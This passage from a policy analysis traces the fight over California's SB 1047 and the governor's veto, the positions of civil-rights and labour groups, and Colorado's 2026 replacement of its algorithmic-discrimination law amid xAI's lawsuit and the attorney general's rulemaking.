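Many opponents wanted the federal government to write the rules. A coalition of industry associations told the Senate committee that President Biden's executive order already required developers to report their safety tests, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology was working on guidelines. The coalition expected SB 1047 to cause confusion over which standards applied and to add to a patchwork of state laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also said the bill was premature and duplicated federal work when it asked Newsom for a veto.

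At the June hearing, Wiener said that apart from its move to ban TikTok, Congress had passed no significant technology law since the 1990s. Amodei agreed that the federal government might in theory be the right body to handle national security risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Later events supported their view. Much of the federal activity that the bill would supposedly have duplicated rested on Biden's order, which President Trump revoked less than four months after the veto.

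Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked Wiener what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were better known. Wiener pointed to data privacy and social media, where legislators had waited and then found the damage hard to undo. Ari Kagan, who testified for Economic Security California Action, did not want California to wait for an "AI Chernobyl". He also argued that under voluntary promises, responsible companies fall behind competitors that skip the precautions. Supporters asked why the companies objected to the bill when they had already promised in Seoul to do much of what it required. The companies may have objected because they could revise their own promises when circumstances changed, and no court would fine them for a mistake.

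### The floor votes

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Nine Republicans and seven Democrats, including Irwin, voted no, and two Republicans voted yes. Thirteen other members answered the roll that morning but did not vote on the bill. Not voting has the same effect as voting no, because a bill needs 41 of the Assembly's 80 votes to pass, however many members vote.

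The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, 30–9. Astral Codex Ten gives the votes as 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate. The Assembly's journal lists later vote changes for several other bills that day but none for SB 1047, so the reason for the different Assembly count is unclear.

### The governor's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, a day before his deadline, while agreeing with much of its purpose. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating risks to national security.

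His first objection was to regulating models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom was right that the bill would have missed some dangerous models, but Wiener had limited it to large ones to protect start-ups, a protection opponents had spent months demanding. Astral Codex Ten remarks that nobody in the campaign had opposed SB 1047 for being too lenient on small models. Newsom's point could justify a broader bill or separate rules for specialised models, but he proposed neither in his veto message.

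Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Those are the criteria of a bill that regulates decisions, such as Colorado's. He said SB 1047 applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. His description was partly misleading, because a shop that used a large model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill. But the model's developer would have had to meet the standards even if all its customers used the model for simple tasks.

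Newsom's demand for evidence was harder to answer. He wanted regulation to follow from an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, a study of how their abilities were developing. He mentioned the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and his own agencies' review of threats to California's infrastructure. In 2024 the case for SB 1047 rested largely on forecasts, since no AI model had caused a critical harm. But Newsom himself said the state could not wait for such a harm before acting. Evidence about what models can do has to come from testing them, and the bill would have required developers to run and record those tests.

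Newsom also said that any law must keep pace with the technology and should not hold back innovation, noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. SB 1047 allowed some flexibility in its protocols and computing thresholds, but little in its $100 million threshold.

Newsom did not mention open-source models or developers' liability for misuse, two of the opponents' main arguments. He came close to rejecting a third, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Either he found those arguments less persuasive than his own, or he chose not to give all his reasons. Astral Codex Ten suspects that he was repaying Conway and other donors. The donations and Conway's apparent lobbying are consistent with that, but he may instead have vetoed the bill because he was worried about his state's most valuable industry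 and had heard objections from eight members of Congress.

Wiener called the veto a setback for public oversight of powerful companies. He complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said it was absurd to suggest that a bill shaped by leading AI researchers had no basis in evidence. In his view, the veto left developers of extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, only unenforceable promises. The legislature never voted on an override.

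### The governor's expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state develop workable safeguards for generative AI, starting with the kind of evidence he had found missing from SB 1047. They were Fei-Fei Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, head of the computing and data science college at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the state's Supreme Court.

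Supporters of SB 1047 were suspicious because Li had been one of the bill's most prominent critics. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had also criticised it, hoped the two sides could still cooperate. He suggested splitting the bill into smaller ones on subjects such as audits, whistleblowers or transparency. Wiener took a similar approach in 2025 with SB 53, which also drew on the expert group's report.

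## How civil-rights groups and AI ethics researchers regarded SB 1047

Groups that work on discrimination, labour rights and privacy played a smaller part in the fight over SB 1047 than AI safety groups and technology companies did. Several supported the bill, and three offered to support it if Wiener changed it. Some of the best-known, including ACLU California Action, are missing from the legislature's lists of both supporters and opponents. AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as biased or invasive software, left even less of a record on the bill.

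### Which groups supported the bill

California's committees list the organisations that register a position on a bill, and CalMatters reproduces the lists for SB 1047 from May, June and early July 2024. In May, the few supporters from outside AI safety and technology included an iron workers' council and Indivisible CA StateStrong, a network of progressive activists. By the privacy committee's hearing on June 18, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) in California and the Latino Community Foundation had joined them. By July 2, the supporters included the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog and TechEquity, which also supported AB 2930.

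These six were a small share of the nearly fifty supporters in July, but the opponents had no similar group. The July list of well over a hundred opponents consisted mostly of start-ups, investors and trade associations, and included no union or well-known civil-rights group. The American Consumer Institute opposed the bill, but it is a free-market think tank.

It is harder to establish why the six supported the bill. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's July analysis quotes only the Latino Community Foundation. At the June hearing, supporters other than the two main witnesses could give only their name, affiliation and position. Kimberly Rosenberger of SEIU gave no reasons for the union's support, according to the transcript on CalMatters.

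TechEquity's published principles give some indication of its position on SB 1047. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted them in an analysis of the bill, and the privacy committee repeated the passage in June. TechEquity wanted developers to have to show that their tools do no harm, and it wanted regulators to address concentrated power in the industry. SB 1047 partly met both demands. But TechEquity also wanted people to have a say in the technology that controls their access to jobs, housing and health care, which is much closer to the purpose of a bill on automated decisions.

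### What the conditional supporters wanted

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Oakland Privacy and the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, registered as "support if amended". Groups can take that position whether they want a small correction or a completely different bill. EFF's representative stated it at the June hearing while standing in the line of opponents, and Bauer-Kahan, who was chairing, said it had thrown her off.

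EFF's requests were closer to opposition than its label suggests. According to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's summary, EFF found the rules for developers abstract and confusing, and it objected that the bill focused on long-term catastrophes instead of the harms AI was already causing. It suggested reducing the bill to CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, which would have removed the rules for frontier developers, including testing, safety protocols and audits. EFF also asked for strong whistleblower protections and a private right of action, perhaps as improvements in case Wiener kept the rest.

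Oakland Privacy wanted a stricter bill. It asked for independent review of any developer's claim that its model was safe enough to be exempt. It also objected to the definition of a safety incident, which included a model acting on its own but not a model doing what a user had asked. Under that part of the definition, a developer might not have had to report a model that complied with a dangerous request.

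The American Economic Liberties Project was more worried about who would control the technology and its regulators. It feared that the planned Frontier Model Division would have too little money to enforce the bill and would be open to conflicts of interest. It also wanted to separate the businesses of renting out computing power and selling AI models, so that a company could not use one to favour the other.

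Wiener met some of these requests. The June amendments required outside audits and removed the exemption that Oakland Privacy distrusted, and the July amendments strengthened the whistleblower section. All three groups had also asked for a private right of action, but the final bill still left enforcement to the attorney general. It also kept the exception for incidents that a user had requested. The July list predates the August amendments, so it doesn't show whether they changed any of the three groups' positions.

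### Groups with no recorded position

None of the lists from May, June or July includes ACLU California Action, Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the AI Now Institute or the Distributed AI Research Institute. The last two are research organisations known for criticising the technology industry's power and the harms of existing AI systems.

The first three had taken positions on AB 2930, so they were following AI bills in California and very probably knew about SB 1047. They may have thought that catastrophic risk was outside their mission, or may have had too few staff to work on both bills. Their members and experts may also have disagreed about the bill. A research institute can publish its views without registering them with a legislature. Any of the five could also have taken a position in August, after these lists came out.

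The lists show that SB 1047 reached the Assembly's last policy committee without the registered support of several groups whose names would have helped it with progressive legislators. The absence of these organisations does not establish that they opposed the bill, quietly approved of it, or all regarded catastrophic risk as a distraction.

### The performers' union and women's groups

More groups from outside the AI world backed the bill in September 2024, when it was awaiting the governor's decision. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) published letters from SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, with 160,000 members; the National Organization for Women (NOW), with about 500,000; and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California.

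SAG-AFTRA had more experience with AI's present harms than most of the bill's supporters. AI had been a major issue in its 2023 strike, and its members had suffered from fake pornography and the theft of their likenesses. The union told Newsom about these problems, but it also described the bill's rules on cyberattacks and biological weapons. It called the bill "a measured first step".

NOW's president, Christian Nunes, wrote in a letter to Newsom that the dangers AI experts had warned about "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". This is plausible for some disasters, such as a long power cut, which is worse for people who cannot afford to leave or who depend on a public hospital. But in the quoted parts of the letter Nunes does not explain how it would happen, and she told The Verge that NOW got involved out of concern about the effects of unregulated AI on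 women more generally. She saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. In the letter, she also reminded Newsom that women had voted for him "time and time again".

Fund Her's president, Valerie McGinty, compared AI to social media, whose harm to children had been hard to reverse. She did not want the state to be "stuck playing catch up again". Her predictions went further than those in the other letters. She warned of a race to build the first AI that could think independently, after which it would be too late for safeguards.

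The Verge suggested that these groups saw strategic value in joining the coalition, since the bill did not address their central concerns. That seems right, but they had not dropped those concerns. SAG-AFTRA had also endorsed a bill on digital copies of performers, and NOW had supported bans on sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent. By late September Newsom had signed two bills on digital replicas. The Verge reported that actors and producers thanked him for both in an open letter and asked him to sign SB 1047, which they said was "about protecting everyone". According to NOW's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*, more than 120 people signed the letter, including J.J. Abrams, Mahershala Ali and Shonda Rhimes.

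The president of the National Association of Voice Actors and a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, treated the two kinds of harm together in a letter of September 19, published on the association's website (Nava Voices, 2024). They asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill that required developers to publish information about their training data. They wanted safeguards based on people's fundamental rights, whether AI caused harm intentionally or not. A year later, the center joined other advocacy groups in asking Newsom to sign SB 53, according to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill*.

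### A catastrophe bill as corporate accountability

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors had taught potential allies to see the bill, which was about catastrophic risks, as a way to make powerful companies answer to the public. These sponsors were Encode Justice, which came from youth organising, and Economic Security California Action, which came from campaigns for economic justice.

Sneha Revanur introduced Encode Justice to the privacy committee as a youth movement for "safe, equitable AI". She spent most of her two minutes on the companies, saying that they were racing to release more powerful models while the public bore the risks, and that history gave no reason to trust an industry to regulate itself when safety reduced its profits. She mentioned large-scale risks without describing a particular disaster. Ari Kagan, speaking for Economic Security California Action, gave examples that included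 a failure of the state's electric grid and another pandemic.

Sunny Gandhi, Encode Justice's vice president of political affairs, combined these approaches in a CalMatters guest commentary, *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt*. He began with biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, then pointed out that Google and Meta had made promises on AI safety and were now lobbying against turning them into law. He compared AI to social media, which he blamed for mental health crises, election interference and the loss of privacy. He ended by asking Californians to choose between sharing AI's benefits widely and letting its harms fall mainly on young people and vulnerable groups.

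The argument that AI companies should keep their safety promises suited a broad coalition. A union member could think an AI-assisted pandemic very unlikely and still agree that a company should keep its promise to test for that risk. The argument also matched much of the bill, which would have required developers to publish their safety protocols, follow them and pay for outside audits.

The comparison with social media was less accurate. SB 1047 would have done almost nothing about teenagers' mental health, misleading political advertisements or the collection of personal data, unless a model caused harm on the scale of mass casualties. Some supporters may have expected more from the bill than its text contained. After the veto, Nunes accused Newsom in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women* of siding with companies that manipulate consumers through the information they see, though the bill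 had no rules against such manipulation.

Gandhi also reported that 82% of voters supported the bill's core provisions. That figure was probably too high, since it was twenty points above the result of the poll whose wording supporters had negotiated with critics. He found that 66% did not trust technology companies to put AI safety first on their own, which may explain why the campaign talked so much about accountability.

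The Latino Community Foundation shared Economic Security California Action's concern about the market power of the largest companies. It wrote that a few corporations dominated technology, and that Latino-led non-profits and small businesses could be left behind without fair access to AI. It supported the bill partly because of CalCompute and the rule on uniform prices. The August amendments removed that rule, but The Verge still counted the foundation among the bill's supporters in September.

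### The objection that catastrophe bills neglect present harms

EFF was the rights group that most clearly wanted attention to move from possible catastrophes to existing harms. Most others who made similar arguments about SB 1047 came from the technology industry.

Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, said he would welcome a law against non-consensual sexual deepfakes, according to Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024). Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the start-up Kentaurus AI, wanted legislators to discuss autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and criminals who clone a relative's voice to steal money. The Chamber of Progress complained that SB 1047 forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications".

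These critics wanted to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves. They also worried that focusing on imagined disasters might leave less attention for people whom AI was already hurting.

The complaint about SB 1047's priorities is more convincing from someone who is trying to protect the people it says the bill neglected. Ng at least named a law he wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed AB 2930, which would have regulated the kind of high-risk application it said SB 1047 ignored. EFF opposed AB 2930 too, but largely because it thought the bill might weaken existing rights.

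Some evidence suggests that SB 1047 used up legislators' attention. At the June hearing, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin said that "this is all we've been hearing about for the last six months". This does not prove that other AI bills suffered, and Irwin's own training-data bill, AB 2013, still reached the governor.

### Yacine Jernite's different objection

Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, told Goldman that he agreed with the bill's aim of making developers more accountable, which he said matched positions Hugging Face had taken on earlier proposals. He objected that its drafters had misunderstood who trains large models, not that the bill addressed the wrong harms.

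The bill seemed to be written with large companies in mind that wanted to put models into their products. Jernite pointed out that public bodies, philanthropic organisations and coalitions of researchers also train models. He thought these less famous models were essential for understanding AI scientifically, and therefore for regulating it well. If compliance were too expensive, researchers might have to study AI through commercial products whose makers decide what outsiders can see.

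The $100 million threshold removed most of this concern in 2024, since very few research projects could spend that much on computing. A wealthy foundation might have, however, and the bill did not exempt non-profit projects. It did not cover governments' own projects, because its duties applied only to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. Hugging Face also had a commercial interest in open models, though that does not make Jernite's description of the field less accurate.

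The Assembly Judiciary Committee attributed a related request to the Stanford Center for AI Safety and the Berkeley AI Research Lab, although neither is on its list of opponents. The request was to exempt academic and non-profit research, on the grounds that peer review and university ethics boards already provided oversight. That oversight was a weak substitute for the bill's safety tests, because ethics boards mainly protect the people who take part in studies and peer reviewers usually judge work after it is finished.

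Jernite's interview is useful, but he was one researcher discussing one version of the bill. His views cannot be generalized to all AI ethics researchers, many of whom worked on subjects the bill did not cover.

### The replies

Wiener answered calls for action on present harms by saying, "You can't do everything in one bill." He told Goldman that other bills in the legislature dealt with algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and AI-generated revenge pornography.

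The results in 2024 mostly support Wiener's argument that a legislature can pass bills on both catastrophic risk and other AI problems. The legislature that passed SB 1047 also passed the bills on digital replicas and AB 2839, which dealt with election deepfakes, and Newsom signed these other bills. But AB 2930, the main bill against algorithmic discrimination and one Wiener had pointed to, died the same week SB 1047 passed.

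The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff went further and treated discrimination and existential risk as one problem. Their analysis of SB 1047, which the privacy committee quoted at length in June, described the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, including its protections against discrimination and its right to a human alternative. They then called the need for regulation "especially urgent" for existential risks. This was a reasonable case for regulating AI in general, but SB 1047 was not a bill about discrimination.

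Supporters could also argue that the bill's whistleblower protections would help people who did not care about catastrophes. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about risks ranging from worsening inequality to human extinction. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking publicly. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help enough, they said, because those laws protected only reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was still legal.

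The Assembly Judiciary Committee responded by extending SB 1047's whistleblower protections to reports of serious risks that broke no law. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI employees who had spoken out about the company, supported the bill, and The Verge linked their support to these protections.

SB 1047's whistleblower provisions offered little to people concerned about present harms. Suppose an engineer at a large developer finds that a model ranks women's job applications lower than men's. The bill's protection for reports to the state would not have covered her, because biased rankings are not a critical harm. If the bias was unlawful, California's existing labour law already protected her when she reported it. Under the July amendments, she could also have used the company's anonymous complaint channel, which had to accept reports of any legal violation by the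 developer.

CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, had broader appeal than any other part of the bill. EFF wanted to keep it even without the safety rules, the Latino Community Foundation praised it, and the Chamber of Progress commended it while opposing the bill. Its supporters disagreed about who should pay for it. The draft allowed private donations, and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that supported SB 1047, warned that the money would probably come from the large companies the bill was meant to regulate. EFF and the American Economic Liberties Project also wanted CalCompute to remain genuinely public.

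A computing cluster open to community groups and universities could have helped researchers study bias as well as biological weapons, but the final bill required only a plan for building it.

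## Colorado's delays, the xAI lawsuit and the replacement law

Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised in June 2024 to narrow SB 24-205 before its main duties began on February 1, 2026. The legislature failed twice in 2025 to rewrite the law. It succeeded in May 2026, a few weeks after a federal lawsuit led the state to suspend enforcement.

### Why legislators could agree only on delay

Colorado's AI task force reported in February 2025, sorting the proposed changes by how much its members agreed on them. They agreed on only a few, mostly minor changes. They remained firmly divided on whether to keep the duty of care, how many small businesses to exempt, whether companies should get time to fix violations, and how far trade secrets should limit what a rejected applicant could learn.

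Rodriguez introduced his amendment bill in late April. It would have removed the duty of reasonable care and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. He dropped it on May 5, two days before the session ended. The same day, Polis, Weiser and several other Democratic leaders asked for a delay until January 2027, but the legislature adjourned without passing one.

Polis called a special session in August 2025, mainly to address a budget gap, and included the AI law on the agenda. Rodriguez proposed replacing the 2024 act with a shorter list of disclosures, but his bill also made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination. An injured person could therefore collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies, which would then have to recover the others' shares itself. Negotiators nearly reached a deal but could not agree on joint liability. Rodriguez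 then cut everything from the bill except a new start date for the act, June 30, 2026. Another 2025 bill would have set the date at October 1.

Both sides could accept a delay without giving up their positions. Companies no longer had to comply by February, and the law's supporters kept the 2024 text, which would still take effect if talks failed again. The new date fell after the next regular session, so legislators had one more chance to agree on changes.

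### What each side wanted

In a December 2024 letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), labour, consumer and civil-rights groups called the 2024 act a welcome step and urged the state to keep its strongest provisions and add to them. They also insisted that the act must not undermine existing civil-rights law, a worry the Electronic Frontier Foundation also had about AB 2930.

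Large developers did not want to be liable for their customers' decisions. They had argued since 2024 that they could not see how an employer used their software, and joint liability would have made the richest company the obvious one to sue.

Most local businesses buy this kind of software rather than build it, so their interests on liability conflicted with those of large developers. An employer cannot inspect a vendor's model and has good reason to want the vendor to pay if the model discriminates. Local firms and large developers could agree on the law's other duties, since both wanted fewer assessments and less paperwork.

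Schools and universities were deployers too, because the act covered admissions and scholarships. They already had to follow federal rules on student records, and the replacement law lets them use their procedures under those rules for notices, corrections and reviews. This suggests that the schools mainly wanted to avoid running a second system. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, lists this among several accommodations that the 2024 act lacked or left underdeveloped.

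### The executive order against state AI laws

Federal pressure against state AI laws grew during the same months. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, so the states remained free to regulate. In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

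The order singled out Colorado and argued that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups. This could happen if a company changed accurate predictions to make the groups' results more equal. But the 2024 act covered only unlawful disparities, so it would usually have allowed an accurate, job-related test.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed Congress or a court. It published a proposed framework for national legislation in March 2026 and got a chance to go to court a few weeks later.

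### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk had supported SB 1047, but his company xAI sued to stop Colorado's law. It filed the case against Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The complaint makes six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* groups them under four headings.

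xAI argues on free speech grounds that developing an AI model is a form of expression, and that the act compelled speech, favoured some viewpoints and burdened users' speech. It says that its Grok model follows evidence and reason, and that the law would force the company to "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's opinions on racial justice, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*.

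This describes a much broader law than the one Colorado passed. The 2024 act dealt mainly with decisions about individuals, not with what a chatbot told its users about race. The claim is more plausible for the act's requirement that companies write and publish statements about discrimination. In a case that raised a related question, a federal court had already refused xAI's request to block AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. The company's appeal was pending in spring 2026.

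**Interstate commerce.** The company also says that Colorado was regulating businesses outside its borders. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork sold in the state, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states.

xAI argued that key provisions were too vague for a company to know how to comply. Colorado businesses had also complained about the act's broad terms, though courts routinely apply standards such as "reasonable care".

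**Equal protection.** The Justice Department took up this claim when it asked to join the case on April 24. It was the first time the department had intervened in a challenge to a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued in its press release that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex, and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

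If the first argument is right and a state may not require companies to avoid unjustified disparate impact, much of employment and housing law since *Griggs* is also in doubt. The second argument was narrower and probably stronger, because the act did contain such an exception.

### The pause in enforcement

Weiser joined xAI in asking for a standstill instead of fighting to enforce the act while the case went on. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted their request and the Justice Department's request to intervene, according to Cole in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. The judge did not have to decide whether the law was constitutional.

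The order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), also covers the replacement law. It bars the attorney general from investigating or suing over violations of SB 24-205, or of any replacement passed in the same session, that occur no later than 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI had until June 11, 2026, to file that request against the new law.

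The case was still pending in October, with enforcement suspended, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). If the order still stands when the court rules on March 1, 2027, for example, Weiser's successor could pursue only violations that occur after March 15, and the state could not enforce the legal duties companies had from January until then.

### How the replacement passed

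Polis had meanwhile convened another working group. According to Boudjalis, in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, the group's proposal, known as the KILO draft, replaced the 2024 act's governance duties with notices, plain-language disclosures, human review and record-keeping. Rodriguez introduced a similar bill, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026. The Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9, both by large majorities, and Polis signed it on May 14.

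Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the change to both industry pressure and the lawsuit. Industry had been applying pressure for two years when the lawsuit was only five weeks old. The standstill had also removed the risk of enforcement on June 30, so legislators could have waited another year if they had only wanted to avoid that date. It seems more likely that the working group had finally found terms that most parties could accept.

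One of those terms settled the dispute over liability. If an applicant wins a discrimination case under Colorado's older laws, the court must now divide fault between the software's developer and its deployer. If the damages are $100,000 and the developer is 60% at fault, the developer's share is $60,000 and the deployer's is $40,000. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The act creates no new joint liability, which protects large developers. But it voids contract terms that would make a deployer cover the developer's share, which protects smaller companies with little power to negotiate.

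Rodriguez called his original law "pretty aggressive" at the signing and said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Senate President James Coleman, another sponsor, recalled applying for a job under the name Rashad and hearing nothing. He said he applied again two weeks later under the name James and got the job.

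Only a comparison of the two applications revealed the problem, which is a good reason to test hiring software. SB 26-189 does not require such comparisons.

### What the new law dropped and kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT) and does not contain the term "algorithmic discrimination". ADMT processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other output used in a decision about an individual. The bill's duties apply if that output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

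| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required of most deployers | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Notice before a decision | Individual notice with details of the system and decision | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
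| Explanation after an adverse decision | Principal reasons and the system's role | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Deployers' records | Three years after last using the system | Three years after each decision |
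| Deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Exempt from several duties, on conditions | No exemption |

The small-business exemption mattered less once the assessments were gone, since most of the exemption concerned them. Still, a shop with ten employees now has the same duties as a bank if it uses software to choose whom to hire. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that the act also covers non-profits.

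Developers must still give deployers a description of the system's intended uses, training data, and known limitations and risks, along with instructions for monitoring and human review. They must also announce important updates. The new law no longer expressly requires them to explain how they tested for bias, although they would have to disclose any known bias as a limitation.

The act drops legal services, so it covers seven areas instead of eight. It excludes advertising, fraud prevention and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to read. Hospitals and other organisations under federal health privacy law are exempt from most duties except when they make employment decisions. The requirement to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot moved to a separate Colorado law on chatbot safety.

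These changes weaken the lawsuit because they remove the two provisions the Justice Department challenged, the requirement that companies prevent disparate impact and the exception for diversity. xAI can still object to the required disclosures, but it may be able to exempt Grok easily. The law exempts a chatbot that provides information if nobody intends or markets it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit that use.

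Most of the replacement act, including its repeal of the old text, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Read literally, the act left the 2024 duties in effect from June 30, 2026, until the end of the year. But the court's order barred enforcement, and Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the old law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

### The rejected applicant under the new law

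Suppose Maria applies to the same Denver delivery company in February 2027. The background database still wrongly shows a gap in her work history, so the software scores her low and the recruiter rejects her without opening her file.

The company could meet its first duty by posting a clear notice on the job application page that says it uses ADMT in hiring and explains how to learn more. It would not have to write to Maria before the decision.

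Within 30 days of rejecting her, the company would have to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. She could then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. Unlike the 2024 law, the act does not expressly require the company to give its principal reasons, but draft rules from the attorney general would restore that requirement.

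Maria could have her work history corrected because it is a fact. She could not have the score corrected, but she could ask for *meaningful human review*. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the available primary evidence, and must not simply defer to the software. The old law also required human review but did not define it.

The phrase "commercially reasonable" is the weak point, because a company that rejects 5,000 applicants a year might argue that it cannot afford to review every rejection. The 2024 act's exceptions to appeal and human review did not mention cost.

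If Maria suspects that the software disadvantages everyone over 50, the new law helps her less than the old one would have. The attorney general can no longer demand an impact assessment, and the company may never have compared applicants by age. She can still sue under the older discrimination laws, and her lawyer could use the notice to show that software influenced the decision and identify the vendor.

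### The attorney general's rules

The legislature left many details to Weiser, who must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. It gave his department $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimate that the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position. His office published a draft on August 11 and held a public hearing on October 26.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) is much more specific than the act. A company would have to give Maria the principal reasons for its decision, her score and the data behind it. Telling her that she failed to meet its internal standards would not be enough. It would also have to disclose any conclusions it drew about her social class from her work history and address. It would have to name every source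 of her data, including the original source if a broker supplied the data.

Companies that already send a notice under federal credit-reporting law could add the information Colorado requires to that notice. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses software and consumer reports to choose 10 of 87 applicants to interview. It must send notices to the other 77, but it can use the federal form with Colorado's information added.

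The hardest question was what counts as a material influence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions. The first would exclude the software's output only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The second would also exclude the output if other evidence played a significantly larger role.

If the recruiter had read Maria's whole file, interviewed her for an hour and also looked at her score, the first definition would probably still cover the decision. Under the second, the company could argue that the interview mattered far more, and if that were true, Maria would have no right to an explanation or a review. In her actual case, both definitions would probably apply, because the software determined which files the recruiter opened.

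The notice also included a question about who should be responsible when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result. Another question was whether developers should have to disclose their tests, or admit that they had done none. A disclosure rule would restore a little of what the 2024 act required.

### Objections from business and consumer groups

Technology associations wanted the law to exempt more systems when a person is involved in the decision. The Consumer Technology Association asked the state to exclude any tool whose output a person independently reviews and can override. CCIA (2026) wanted a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the act if a person keeps full authority over the decision. It also asked about software that predicts how many workers a shift needs, such as 40, without choosing which ones. That request is reasonable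 because such a forecast does not evaluate anyone. Excluding every tool that a person can override would be much more damaging, because a recruiter with that authority may rarely use it.

The department chose the second, narrower definition in a revised draft of October 6. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the choice but had many objections, which Crenshaw (2026) sets out in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The draft creates a presumption that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome matched it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but a company can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, and it is the only party likely to have that evidence.

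Crenshaw also wants companies to disclose only categories of data sources, such as "public records", because tracing every source through a chain of vendors may be impossible. This could be difficult for a large employer with several data brokers. But if Maria learns only that the company used "public records", she cannot find the database with the mistake and will probably have the same problem with her next application.

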